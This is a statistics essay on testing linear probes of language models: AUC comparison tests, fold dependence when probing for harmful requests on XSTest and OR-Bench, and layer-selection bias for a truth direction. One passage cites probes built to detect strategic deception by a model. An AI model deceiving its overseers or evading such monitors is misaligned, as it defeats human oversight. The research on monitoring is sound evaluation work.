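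This holds with or without refitting. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes between testing whether one fitted classifier differs from chance and testing whether any such classifier can be learned, but both tests have chance as their null. One specialised exception is a test for a difference in AUC that Braun and Alonzo developed in *A modified sign test for comparing paired ROC curves* (2008). It shuffles the labels separately for each of two diagnostic measurements and remains valid when the measurements use different scales.

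### Tests for a margin on one dataset

Most researchers have one dataset rather than 11, so they have to test the margin across examples. Several tests do this, with different null hypotheses. The table below follows Dietterich (1998), *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, in separating questions about fitted classifiers from questions about the learning algorithms that produce them.

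| Test | Null hypothesis | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Score swap | The two classifiers' scores, on a common scale, are interchangeable within each example | Fitted classifiers |
| DeLong's test | The two classifiers have the same AUC in the population | Fitted classifiers |
| Paired bootstrap | The two classifiers have the same AUC in the population | Fitted classifiers |
| McNemar's test | The two classifiers have the same error rate at their thresholds | Fitted classifiers |
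| Five repetitions of twofold cross-validation | The two procedures have the same error rate, averaged over training sets | Training procedures |

**Score swap.** For each example, the researcher flips a coin to decide whether the probe and the baseline exchange scores. The researcher recomputes the margin after each round of flips and counts how often it is at least as large as the original margin. The scores must be on the same scale before they are swapped. If the probe outputs probabilities and the baseline outputs token counts, a swapped prompt would land above every unswapped one in the probe's scores, regardless of its label. Converting both sets of scores to ranks fixes this. Suppose two classifiers rank four prompts as follows, with 4 as the most suspicious.

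| Prompt | Probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Safe 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe 2 | 1 | 2 |

The probe's AUC is 1 and the baseline's is 0.5, a margin of 0.5. Only two of the 16 possible sets of swaps give a margin that large: swapping nothing, and swapping only the first prompt's two ranks, which are equal. So the one-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

Kooklan (2026), in *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels*, used this test to compare ways of labelling knee scans when only 58 scans had expert labels. Each scan had scores for 12 findings, and Kooklan swapped all 12 together because findings from one knee are related. The scores for a harmful request and its harmless rewording should likewise be swapped together. Kooklan also points out that interchangeable scores are a stronger condition than equal AUCs. One classifier might rank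 nine tenths of the unsafe prompts above every safe prompt and the rest below every safe prompt, while another makes small mistakes everywhere. Both could have an AUC of 0.9, but their scores would not be interchangeable, so a small p-value can reflect differences other than unequal AUCs.

**DeLong's test** estimates the standard error of the margin directly. For each unsafe prompt, it computes the share of safe prompts that the unsafe prompt outranks under the probe, minus the same share under the baseline. For each safe prompt, it does the same with the share of unsafe prompts that outrank it. Each list of differences averages to the margin. If the lists have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error is √(s₁²/225 + s₂²/225) with 225 prompts in each class. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the standard error is 0.028, so the margin must exceed about 0.055 to be significant at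 the two-sided 5% level. The test assumes that the estimated margin is roughly normal, which Kooklan considered doubtful with only 9 to 35 positive scans per finding.

In a **paired bootstrap**, the researcher draws examples from the dataset with replacement, computes both classifiers' AUCs on the same draw and records the margin. *pROC*, a software package for comparing classifiers, does this 2,000 times by default and divides the observed margin by the standard deviation of the resampled margins. Using the same draw for both classifiers preserves the correlation between their AUCs, as *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) explains. Sadhu and colleagues drew whole pairs of texts for the same reason that Kooklan swapped whole scans. The bootstrap does not assume interchangeable scores, but it reaches a p-value indirectly, by estimating how much the margin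 varies.

**McNemar's test** compares the yes-or-no decisions of two classifiers, using only the prompts that exactly one of them gets wrong. Suppose the baseline alone is wrong on 26 prompts and the probe alone on 12. The test statistic is (|26 − 12| − 1)²/(26 + 12) = 4.4. This exceeds 3.84, the 5% critical value of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the error rates differ significantly. Changing either classifier's decision threshold can change this result without changing either AUC.

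All four tests treat the scores or decisions as fixed, so none of them measures how much the margin would change with another training set. Dietterich names this as one of two shortcomings of McNemar's test for comparing learning algorithms. The other is that setting aside a test set leaves fewer examples for training. Out-of-fold scores reduce that problem, but they make variation between training sets harder to account for, because they come from several fitted probes whose training sets overlap.

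Dietterich proposes comparing procedures by splitting the data into random halves five times, training both classifiers on each half and testing them on the other. The ten differences in error rate then reflect variation in the training data as well as the test data. In Dietterich's experiments, this method kept false positives at an acceptable level, while a t-test on tenfold cross-validation results produced somewhat too many. The drawback is that each classifier trains on only half of the examples, or 225 in a dataset of 450 prompts.

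## Harmful-request probes on XSTest and the dependence between folds

The score swap, DeLong's test and the paired bootstrap all require independent examples or groups of examples. Safety prompts often aren't independent, because people write them from templates or turn one prompt into several. Ignoring this can distort both the AUC and its error bar. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, dealt with the problem by holding out whole types of prompt. Tsatsos mainly wanted to find out whether a probe for harmful requests still works after developers train its model further, but also compared the probes with text-only classifiers on the same folds.

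### Eighteen prompt types in eight groups

The prompts come from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of 450 one-sentence questions that test whether chatbots refuse harmless requests that sound alarming. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. One type uses homonyms, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Others ask about violence in video games, the definitions of alarming words, or the private details of fictional characters. The other 200 prompts are unsafe contrasts, which the researchers made by changing safe prompts as little as possible, for example by asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. Each safe type has its own contrast type of 25 prompts, except that the two types about discrimination share one, as do the two about privacy. The set therefore has 18 types, and all the prompts in a type have the same label, safe or unsafe.

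Tsatsos merged the 18 types into eight groups, each with a contrast type and the one or two safe types it contrasts with. Six groups have 25 safe and 25 unsafe prompts, while the discrimination and privacy groups have 50 safe and 25 unsafe. Each group is one fold. With one group held out, the procedure runs as follows.

1. For every layer of the model, compute a difference-of-means direction from six of the seven training groups and score it on the seventh. Do this with each of the seven left out in turn, and keep the layer with the best average.
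2. At that layer, standardise the activations (averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt) and fit a logistic regression probe on all seven groups.
3. Fit three TF-IDF classifiers on the same seven groups, using single words, words plus word pairs, and sequences of three to five characters. A fourth baseline, the number of characters in the prompt, needs no fitting.
4. Score the held-out group with the probe and all four baselines, and compute an AUC for each.

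The reported figures are averages of the eight AUCs, one per fold. Pooling all 450 scores into a single AUC could have introduced the base-rate bias that Parker and colleagues measured, because unsafe prompts make up 43.8% of the training set in six folds and 46.7% in the other two.

| Base model | Mean probe AUC | Mean margin over the character classifier | Folds with a positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
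| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | +0.149 | 8 of 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | +0.179 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.171 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.203 | 8 of 8 |

The character classifier was the best text baseline, with a mean AUC of 0.728. The classifiers using single words, words plus word pairs, and length had AUCs of 0.679, 0.680, and 0.508. Tsatsos picked the strongest of the four by its held-out AUC, so any luck in that choice favors the baseline over the probes. The choice of layer mattered little. With one fixed layer per model, the probes' AUCs were between 0.889 and 0.934.

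### Why random folds would mislead

Because each of the 18 types has only one label, a classifier could get an AUC of 1 under random folds by recognising the types and learning which are unsafe, without representing harm at all. With five random folds, about 20 of the 25 prompts of each type are in the training set, which may be enough to learn the type if its prompts have a recognisable form. For example, "What is LSD?" looks a lot like the other safe requests for definitions. A probe that had learned to recognise types would be no use for a kind of request that XSTest doesn't contain.

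Röttger and colleagues made the types harder to recognise by varying the vocabulary and syntax within each, for example by never using the same homonym twice. This limits what a word-count classifier can learn about a type, but a language model's activations may still represent that a question is about a video game or a celebrity's address. Random folds could therefore raise the probe's AUC more than the baseline's.

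Random folds could also lower the baseline's AUC. Suppose the question about killing a person is in the training set and the one about killing a Python process is in the test fold. A word-count classifier will have learned to associate "kill" with unsafe prompts, which pushes its score for the Python question in the wrong direction. With five random folds, a prompt and its contrast are in different folds about 80% of the time. This may affect a probe less, because the activations depend on the whole question. Both effects would make the probe's margin look larger than it is for new types of prompt.

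Keeping each prompt in the same fold as its contrast would create 200 small groups and stop this leak, but the types would still be recognisable. Holding out the 18 types one at a time would keep each held-out type out of the training set, but its contrasts would still be there with the opposite label. Each held-out fold would also contain only one class, so its AUC would be undefined. The eight merged groups avoid these problems. With them, the AUC measures performance on types absent from the training set, whereas with 200 small groups it would measure performance on new prompts of familiar types.

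### Tokens within a dialogue

Dependence can be even stronger when the examples are tokens. Some probes score every token of a response, so one long dialogue supplies hundreds of examples that share a label, a subject and a style. If a dialogue's tokens are split between the training and test folds, a probe can score well by using features specific to that dialogue. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all tokens from a dialogue in the same fold.

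Grouping makes the AUC fair, but an error bar that counts tokens as independent will still be too narrow. Suppose there are k dialogues of m tokens each, every token's score has variance σ², any two scores from the same dialogue have correlation ρ, and scores from different dialogues are uncorrelated. The mean of all km scores then has variance

(σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of tokens by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tokens that would give an equally precise estimate of the mean.

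With 17 dialogues of 100 tokens and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 1,700 tokens therefore carry about as much information as 34 independent ones, and an error bar based on 1,700 would be about seven times too narrow. Making the dialogues longer hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 17/0.5 = 34, but doubling the number of dialogues doubles the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,700 tokens are equivalent to about 156 independent ones.

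The formula is only a guide for probes. It assumes that dialogues have equal lengths and that all pairs of tokens in a dialogue are equally correlated, but neighbouring tokens are usually more alike than distant ones. It also describes a mean score, whereas the AUC is an average over pairs of examples.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes that distinguish honest from deceptive responses by a 70-billion-parameter model. A researcher who later tried similar probes on smaller models reused a set of roleplaying dialogues from that work, only 84 of which were honest. A single held-out split contained about 17 honest dialogues, and the AUC varied from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed. The researcher switched to five folds made of whole dialogues, so that every honest dialogue counted in the result, and got an AUC of 0.94 for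 an 8-billion-parameter model.

Whole prompts can have a large design effect too, and the length baseline on XSTest roughly shows how large. This baseline is not trained, so its AUC varies between folds only because the prompts differ. If the prompts were independent and their length uninformative, the AUC of each fold would have a standard deviation of about 0.08. The actual AUCs range from 0.21 to 0.83, and the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.23. The variance is therefore around eight times what independent prompts would produce, as if there were a little over 50 prompts instead of 450. This is probably because unsafe prompts are consistently longer than safe ones in some groups and consistently shorter in others. The probes may vary less between groups than length does, but treating the 450 prompts as independent would be risky for them as well.

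### What the folds have in common

Classifiers that need training add another source of dependence. Each fold's probe trains on seven groups, and any two folds share six of those groups. Each test group is also in the training set of every other fold. A group of misleading prompts would therefore affect seven of the eight probes, and their AUCs would tend to fall together.

The usual error bar does not account for this shared variation. Suppose the margin in each fold has variance v and the margins in any two folds have covariance c. The mean of the eight margins then has variance (v + 7c)/8. The usual formula estimates this variance by dividing the sample variance of the eight margins by 8. The expected sample variance is v − c, so the estimate is (v − c)/8 on average, which is too small by c. The sample variance depends only on the differences between the margins, so it would not change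 if the shared training data raised all eight margins by 0.05.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no formula can correct this for all distributions of data. They consider n independent examples in random folds of m, and write the variance of the cross-validation estimate as

θ = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n.

Here σ² is the variance of the error on one example, ω is the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. If γ is zero, this is the design-effect formula with folds in place of dialogues and with ρ = ω/σ².

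The proof first shows that any unbiased estimator must be a weighted sum of products of two errors. If μ is the mean error, the expected product is σ² + μ² for an error multiplied by itself, ω + μ² for two errors from the same fold, and γ + μ² for two errors from different folds. To match the σ², ω and γ terms in θ, the total weights on these three kinds of product must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. But θ has no μ² term, so the weights would also have to add up to 0. They add up to 1, so no unbiased estimator exists.

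The argument about averages of errors on single examples also works for an average of fold AUCs, with folds as the units. The weights on v and c would have to be 1/8 and 7/8, which add up to 1, but again they would have to add up to 0.

Bengio and Grandvalet point out that the theorem still applies when cross-validation is repeated with new random folds, because every repeat uses the same data. The theorem also covers the difference in error between two algorithms on the same folds. It doesn't give the size of the bias in a particular case. In their linear regression simulations, γ contributed a lot to the variance when samples were small. When the data contained outliers, its contribution was still comparable to that of σ² even with 20 examples per free parameter.

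Tsatsos cites this result and calls the study's 95% intervals "nominal", meaning they are narrower than the true uncertainty by an unknown amount. The conclusions rest instead on the agreement between the four models and on a second set of prompts.

### Two ways to widen the interval

A researcher who still wants an interval can accept some bias and add a plausible allowance for the dependence. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derive such a correction for J random splits of a dataset into training and test sets. If the results of any two splits have correlation r, the variance of the mean over all J splits is the expected sample variance times 1/J + r/(1 − r), whereas the usual formula multiplies by only 1/J. Since r is unknown, they set it to the fraction of the data in the test set, so r/(1 − r) becomes the ratio of test set size to training set size.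 With eight folds, the multiplier rises from 1/8 to 1/8 + 1/7, which makes the interval √(15/7), or 1.46, times as wide.

This value of r uses the simplifying assumption that the error on an example depends on the example and the size of the training set, but not on which other examples are in the training set. Two random test sets that each contain an eighth of the data share, on average, an eighth of their examples, so their results have a correlation of 1/8. Cross-validation's test folds never overlap, so under the same assumption their results would be uncorrelated and the correction would be unnecessary. The results are actually correlated because of shared training data, which the assumption ignores, so the correction is a rule of thumb for cross-validation.

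Nadeau and Bengio checked the correction by simulation, comparing a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier on 500 samples of 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset. A t-test without the correction rejected true null hypotheses far more often than the intended 10% of the time. The corrected test rejected them about 10% of the time or slightly less. These simulations used random splits, so they don't show how accurate the correction is for eight folds made of different prompt types.

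On XSTest, the correction widens the character classifier's interval from 0.728 ± 0.080 to 0.728 ± 0.117. The smallest probe margin is 0.149, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its corrected interval would include zero only if the standard deviation of the eight fold margins was above 0.12. The character classifier's AUCs have a standard deviation of about 0.10 across folds, so the margin's corrected interval probably excludes zero, but not by much. On the study's main question, only one of the eight changes in AUC after further training had a nominal interval that excluded zero. This was a gain of 0.027 ± 0.012 for Qwen2.5-14B after instruction tuning, and the corrected interval of ± 0.018 also excludes zero.

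Bates and colleagues instead estimate the necessary width from the data. Their method, which they call nested cross-validation, measures how far cross-validation estimates tend to be from the truth. Tsatsos's nested cross-validation has a different purpose, which is to choose a layer.

1. Set one of K folds aside, and run cross-validation on the other K − 1 to estimate the error.
2. Fit the model on all K − 1 folds and measure its error on the fold set aside. Square the difference between this error and the estimate from step 1.
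3. Calculate the variance of the individual errors in the fold set aside, and divide it by their number. This estimates how much of the squared difference comes from the noise of a small test fold.
4. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions into folds. Average the results of step 2 and subtract the average of step 3.

The remainder estimates the mean squared error of cross-validation on K − 1 folds, and they rescale it slightly for the full dataset. The subtraction works because the held-out fold gives an unbiased measurement of the fitted model's true error, so the average squared difference is the squared error of the cross-validation estimate plus that fold's noise.

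In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 90 examples, 1,000 features and a penalised logistic regression, ordinary 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage. Like a typical probe, this model had many more features than training examples, although only four of the features carried any signal. In the same kind of setting, intervals from the nested method missed about 13% of the time. The nested method took about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) aims to reduce this computation for one class of models.

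The nested method assumes independent examples and a measure of performance that averages a loss over single examples. Bates and colleagues leave dependent data and comparisons between two models to future work. The AUC is not an average over single examples, but this may not be a serious obstacle, since *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) adapts the method to the C-index, a similar ranking measure for survival times. The groups in XSTest are a bigger problem. The prompts divide into these eight groups in only one way, so the method would average just eight squared differences, whereas Bates and colleagues used 200 random divisions. Step 3 would also underestimate the noise, because prompts in the same group resemble one another. The method would then subtract too little and make the interval too wide.

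### Eight positive margins

A sign-flip test on the eight fold margins does not require an estimate of their variance. All eight margins are positive for each of the four models, so each model's one-sided p-value is 1/256, the smallest possible with eight margins. The margins average 0.15 or more, but the p-value would be the same if they averaged 0.02 and were all still positive.

The calculation assumes that the eight signs are independent under the null hypothesis, which is only approximately true because the folds share training data. If the margins are normally distributed around zero and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, all eight are positive with probability 1/9. With a correlation of 1/8, the value implied by Nadeau and Bengio's correction, the probability is about 0.018. The true correlation is unknown, but a value as high as 0.5 seems unlikely because the probe and the text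 classifier train on the same prompts. A misleading group would probably harm both, and the effect would partly cancel out of the margin.

The four models are not independent replications, so their p-values can't be multiplied to give about one in 4 billion. Tsatsos tested them on the same 450 prompts in the same eight groups, and subtracted the same text classifier's AUCs from all four. If that classifier happens to do badly on the homonyms, all four margins for that group go up. Three of the models also belong to the Qwen2.5 family. A valid test would flip the signs of a group's four margins together, which leaves 256 patterns and a p-value of 1/256. The agreement between models is good evidence that the margin doesn't depend on a quirk of one model, but the margin could still depend on the particular prompts used.

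In one side analysis, Tsatsos treated the four models as independent observations to test whether a transferred probe keeps more of the separation between the classes than a simple geometric argument predicts. A t-test on the four averages gave p = 0.035, and Tsatsos labelled the result exploratory. A one-sided sign-flip test on four values cannot give a p-value below 1/16.

### The check on OR-Bench

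Tsatsos tested the probes on prompts by other authors, using the benchmark from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). To build it, Cui and colleagues had a language model write toxic prompts and then rewrite each one into five that sound harmful but aren't. Three other language models voted on whether each result was safe. From the 80,000 safe prompts, Cui and colleagues selected a "hard" subset that several of the largest or newest models refuse to answer.

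Tsatsos trained each probe and text classifier once on all 450 XSTest prompts, using the fixed layers, and then measured how well they separated 655 toxic OR-Bench prompts from 1,319 hard ones. The text classifier's AUC was 0.640.

| Base model | Probe AUC on XSTest | Probe AUC on OR-Bench | Margin on XSTest | Margin on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | +0.149 | +0.107 |
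| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | +0.179 | +0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | +0.171 | +0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | +0.203 | +0.200 |

The probes still beat the text classifier, but the average margin fell from about 0.18 to 0.10. The margin barely changed for the largest model and almost disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B. Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest model kept more of its margin than the two mid-sized models.

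For Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% intervals of the probe (0.642 to 0.694) and the text classifier (0.615 to 0.666) overlap. Because both scored the same prompts, a paired bootstrap of the margin would be more sensitive than comparing intervals. Tsatsos also treated the OR-Bench prompts as independent, although some may be rewritings of the same toxic prompt. If all of them came in groups of five with a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2 and the intervals about 1.5 times too narrow. The actual effect is probably smaller for the hard prompts, because only about one in 60 of the safe prompts is in the hard subset, and many of those have no other rewriting of the same toxic prompt there.

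The margins differ partly because the two datasets put different classifiers at a disadvantage. Röttger and colleagues deliberately used alarming words in both classes, which makes XSTest hard for word-count classifiers. Cui and colleagues chose the hard prompts because language models wrongly refuse them. This may make them hard for probes too, since a probe uses a language model's activations. Neither margin is a good estimate of what a probe would add on ordinary traffic, where harmful and harmless requests may differ much more in their wording.

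Wrong labels may also lower the OR-Bench scores. Cui and colleagues calculate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are actually toxic. That would be around 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts, more than the entire hard subset. Toxic prompts may be much more common in the hard subset than in the full collection, because models are especially likely to refuse them. If they made up a tenth of the hard subset, even a perfect detector of harm would have an AUC of only 0.95.

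The probes' mistakes suggest that they respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. Tsatsos also tested them on 500 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. The probes separated these from the toxic prompts with AUCs of 0.944 to 0.998. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the ordinary ones, but also 29% to 42% of the hard prompts. XSTest was probably easier in this respect because its safe prompts were all written to be clearly safe to a human reader, while many OR-Bench prompts are closer to the borderline.

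The grouped folds on XSTest could not have revealed this weakness because they held out only a type of prompt. The training and test prompts still shared the same authors, one-sentence format and method of making contrasts. The scale of the scores didn't carry over to OR-Bench either. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

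## A truth direction chosen as the best of 29 layers

Researchers can fit a probe on any of a language model's dozens of layers, but they don't know in advance which will work best. On XSTest, Tsatsos chose the layer inside the training folds. A simpler approach is to compute an out-of-fold AUC at every layer and report the highest. Each AUC is a fair estimate for its own layer, but the highest is probably inflated by luck. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured how large this inflation could be when searching for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

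### Paired statements and a direction fitted almost without labels

The statements come in pairs that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." One dataset has 45 pairs on common facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and currencies. A second has 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection that includes many obscure facts, and a third has 250 pairs that mix CounterFact with the TruthfulQA benchmark. The main experiments use Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 blocks, so there are 29 layers to scan, counting the input embedding.

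At each layer, Vicidomini subtracts the false sentence's activations at the full stop from the true sentence's, giving a difference vector dᵢ for each pair. The truth direction is the unit vector v that maximises the sum of (v·dᵢ)² over the training pairs, which is the top right-singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the dᵢ. Squaring removes the sign of each term, so swapping the true and false labels in any pair leaves v unchanged. Vicidomini uses the labels only to choose which end of the direction means "true" and, later, to compute the AUC.

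Cross-validation uses five folds, with both members of each pair kept in the same fold. Under Vicidomini's protocol, the direction, its calibration, its orientation and the choice of layer must all come from training data. The results below are for layer 16, and the last column comes from the permutation test for the single direction.

| Dataset | Pairs | AUC of the direction | AUC of a full logistic probe | p |
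|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.005 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.005 |

### Shuffling through the layer scan

The permutation test repeats the search for the best layer as well as the fit.

1. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether its true and false labels trade places.
2. Run the whole pipeline on the new labels, at all 29 layers.
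3. Record the highest held-out AUC of any layer.
4. Repeat this B = 200 times and compute the p-value from the recorded maxima.

None of the 200 shuffled maxima reached the real value on any of the three datasets, so each p-value is 1/201, or 0.005. This is the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give, which is why datasets with such different AUCs share it. For the common facts, the shuffled maxima averaged 0.588 and had a 95th percentile of 0.664, both far below the real AUC of 0.938. The mixed dataset's AUC of 0.638 is significant despite being below 0.664, because chance AUCs vary much less with its 250 pairs than with the 45 pairs of common facts.

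The shuffled maxima also help clarify how Vicidomini chose the layer. The paper says the layer is chosen on the training folds, but defines the test statistic as the maximum held-out AUC over layers. If the choice had depended only on the training pairs, the shuffled AUCs would average about 0.5, because the coin flips in the held-out pairs would not have affected it. Their average of 0.588 implies that the pipeline took the maximum over the held-out AUCs. The p-value accounts for this because every shuffle takes the same maximum, but the 0.938 is not corrected for it and is probably a little too high.

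### How high the best useless layer scores

If a classifier's scores are fixed and the labels of n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples are shuffled freely, the AUC has variance (n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12n₊n₋). Hai and Li (2026) use this classical formula in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* to work out how weak a signal a probe can detect. With 100 true and 100 false statements, the variance is 201/120,000 and the standard error is 0.041.

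The largest of 29 independent standard normal numbers is 2.03 on average. The best of 29 independent useless layers would therefore have an AUC of about 0.58 on average (0.5 + 2.03 × 0.041). The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of layers.

| Independent useless layers | Average AUC of the best | 95th percentile of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.567 |
| 5 | 0.548 | 0.595 |
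| 10 | 0.563 | 0.605 |
| 29 | 0.583 | 0.619 |
| 100 | 0.603 | 0.634 |

Comparing the best of 29 such layers with the single-layer threshold of 0.567 would give a "significant" result 77% of the time. Most of the inflation comes from the first few layers searched, and going from 29 to 100 layers adds only 0.02.

Cross-validation raises these figures because each fold's scores depend on the labels in the other folds. Hai and Li ran their whole pipeline on noise features and found that pooled out-of-fold AUCs varied 1.20 to 1.31 times as much as the formula predicts. With that much spread, the best of 29 independent layers would have an average AUC of 0.60 to 0.61.

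Real layers are not independent, which lowers the figures. Each transformer block adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at layer 17 is the vector at layer 16 plus one update. If a random labelling happens to match some feature of the statements at layer 16, such as their subject matter, it will probably match at layer 17 too. Scanning both layers is therefore only slightly more likely to find a chance match than scanning one.

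To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the chance errors of any two layers' AUCs have correlation r. Each error is then the sum of a part common to all layers, which accounts for a fraction r of the variance, and a part specific to the layer, which accounts for the remaining 1 − r. Only the specific part affects which layer scores best, so the average inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the best of 29 layers has an average AUC of 0.559 instead of 0.583, and with r = 0.9 the average is 0.526. In a real model, the correlation falls with the distance between layers, so no single value of r fits.

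For Vicidomini's 45 pairs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.061, and the best of 29 independent layers would have an average AUC of 0.62. With shuffled labels, the best layer's AUC averaged 0.588. Correlation between layers probably explains much of the gap, although the paired design may also contribute, because swapping the labels within a pair barely changes the AUC when the two sentences have similar scores.

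### One shuffle for all layers

The test keeps the correlation between layers only if each shuffle applies the same swaps at every layer. The real data have one set of labels for all 29 layers, so each shuffled dataset must too. With new swaps for each layer, the shuffled AUCs would be nearly independent and their maximum would be too high. In the simple model with r = 0.9, the null maxima would average 0.583 instead of 0.526, and the test would miss weak but real signals.

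With other statistics, the same mistake produces false positives instead. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) wanted to find the first layer at which a probe can locate binding sites in a protein-structure model with 48 blocks. One possible rule picks the first run of three consecutive layers whose scores exceed a 5% threshold. If layers were independent, such a run would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. When they used the same shuffle at every layer, it occurred in 12% to 17% of shuffled datasets. Requiring five consecutive layers reduced the rate to 4% to 7%.

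*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) states the general principle, which it calls aggregation-aware calibration. The null distribution should consist of the same summary the researcher reports, such as a maximum or an average of the top few values, recomputed after each shuffle. For a maximum, this is the "maxT" procedure that Westfall and Young published in 1993.

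The paper is about the hypothesis that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, come to represent the world in the same way as they grow. Researchers often test this by comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another and reporting the best match. Two networks of 30 layers have 900 pairs to compare, and deeper networks have more, so deeper networks can look more alike by chance. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the best match score was systematically higher with 128 layers per network than with two. Calibrating the maximum removed this trend, while calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum did not.

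Gröger and colleagues then reanalysed 204 pairs of real vision and language models. The similarity of the two models' overall geometry had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration and 0.45 after it. That drop reflects more than the choice of layers, because the calibration also removes inflation caused by longer activation vectors. A measure of whether two models agree on which examples are close neighbours kept its correlation of about 0.85.

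### Correcting the estimate

Rerunning the layer scan in every shuffle makes the p-value valid, but the reported AUC is still the highest of 29, which tends to inflate it. Subtracting the average inflation in the shuffled runs would usually overcorrect. No layer can predict shuffled labels better than chance, so luck alone determines which one scores highest. With the real labels, if one layer is much better than the rest, it will have the highest AUC in almost any sample, and that AUC will hardly be inflated. The inflation depends on how many layers are nearly tied for best and how noisy their AUCs are, and the shuffled runs don't measure either.

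Nested cross-validation corrects the estimate by choosing the layer without using the examples that will test it. It works as follows for 45 pairs split into five folds.

1. Set aside one fold of nine pairs.
2. Divide the other 36 pairs into four inner folds of nine. At each of the 29 layers, fit the direction on three inner folds and compute its AUC on the fourth, leaving out each inner fold in turn. Average the four AUCs.
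3. Take the layer with the highest average and fit the direction again on all 36 pairs.
4. Score the nine pairs from step 1 with this direction only, and compute the AUC.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five AUCs.

This takes 5 × (4 × 29 + 1) = 585 fits, compared with 145 for ordinary cross-validation at every layer. The five outer folds may choose different layers, so the resulting AUC estimates the performance of the procedure "find the best layer, then fit a direction there" rather than that of layer 16. Scores from different layers can be on very different scales, which is another reason to average the fold AUCs instead of pooling the scores. To get a layer for actual use, the researcher runs steps 2 and 3 once on all 45 pairs.

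A nested AUC can still be above 0.5 by luck, so it needs its own p-value. To get one, the researcher can shuffle the labels many times and rerun the whole nested procedure after each shuffle. With 200 shuffles this takes 117,000 more fits, which is feasible for a simple direction but would take a lot of compute for a slower probe.

Nesting the layer choice inside the training folds matters more when a probe is compared with a text baseline. If the probe uses the best of 29 layers on the test data and the word-count classifier has a single configuration, the probe's margin includes luck from the layer choice. Nesting removes that advantage. Rerunning the layer scan in each label shuffle doesn't correct the margin, because shuffled labels can test only whether a classifier beats chance. The score swap and DeLong's test don't correct it either, because they use the chosen layer's scores without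 accounting for how the layer was chosen.

### Gene expression and brain imaging

Genetics researchers ran into this problem with datasets that had a few dozen patients and thousands of genes, much as a probe's training data may have a few hundred prompts and thousands of activations. In 2002, Ambroise and McLachlan showed that choosing the genes on the full dataset and cross-validating only the classifier gives error estimates that are far too low. The estimated error can be close to zero even when the two groups of patients do not differ at all. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* reports that the mistake still appeared in a fairly large number of publications after it had become well known.

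Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied a less obvious version that is closer to picking a layer. They simulated datasets of 40 samples in two equal classes, with 6,000 features of pure noise, used cross-validation to tune a classifier's settings, and recorded the cross-validated error at the best settings. The true error was 50%, and guessing the 40 labels by coin flip would give an error below 30% about 0.3% of the time. The tuned estimate was below 30% in 18.5% of datasets for a nearest-centroid method with one tuned setting, and in 38% for a support vector machine with two. Nested cross-validation brought the estimates close to the error on independent data.

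*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that the statistician Stone defined this remedy before Varma and Simon, under the name "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". Varma and Simon's contribution was to show how large the bias can be in practice.

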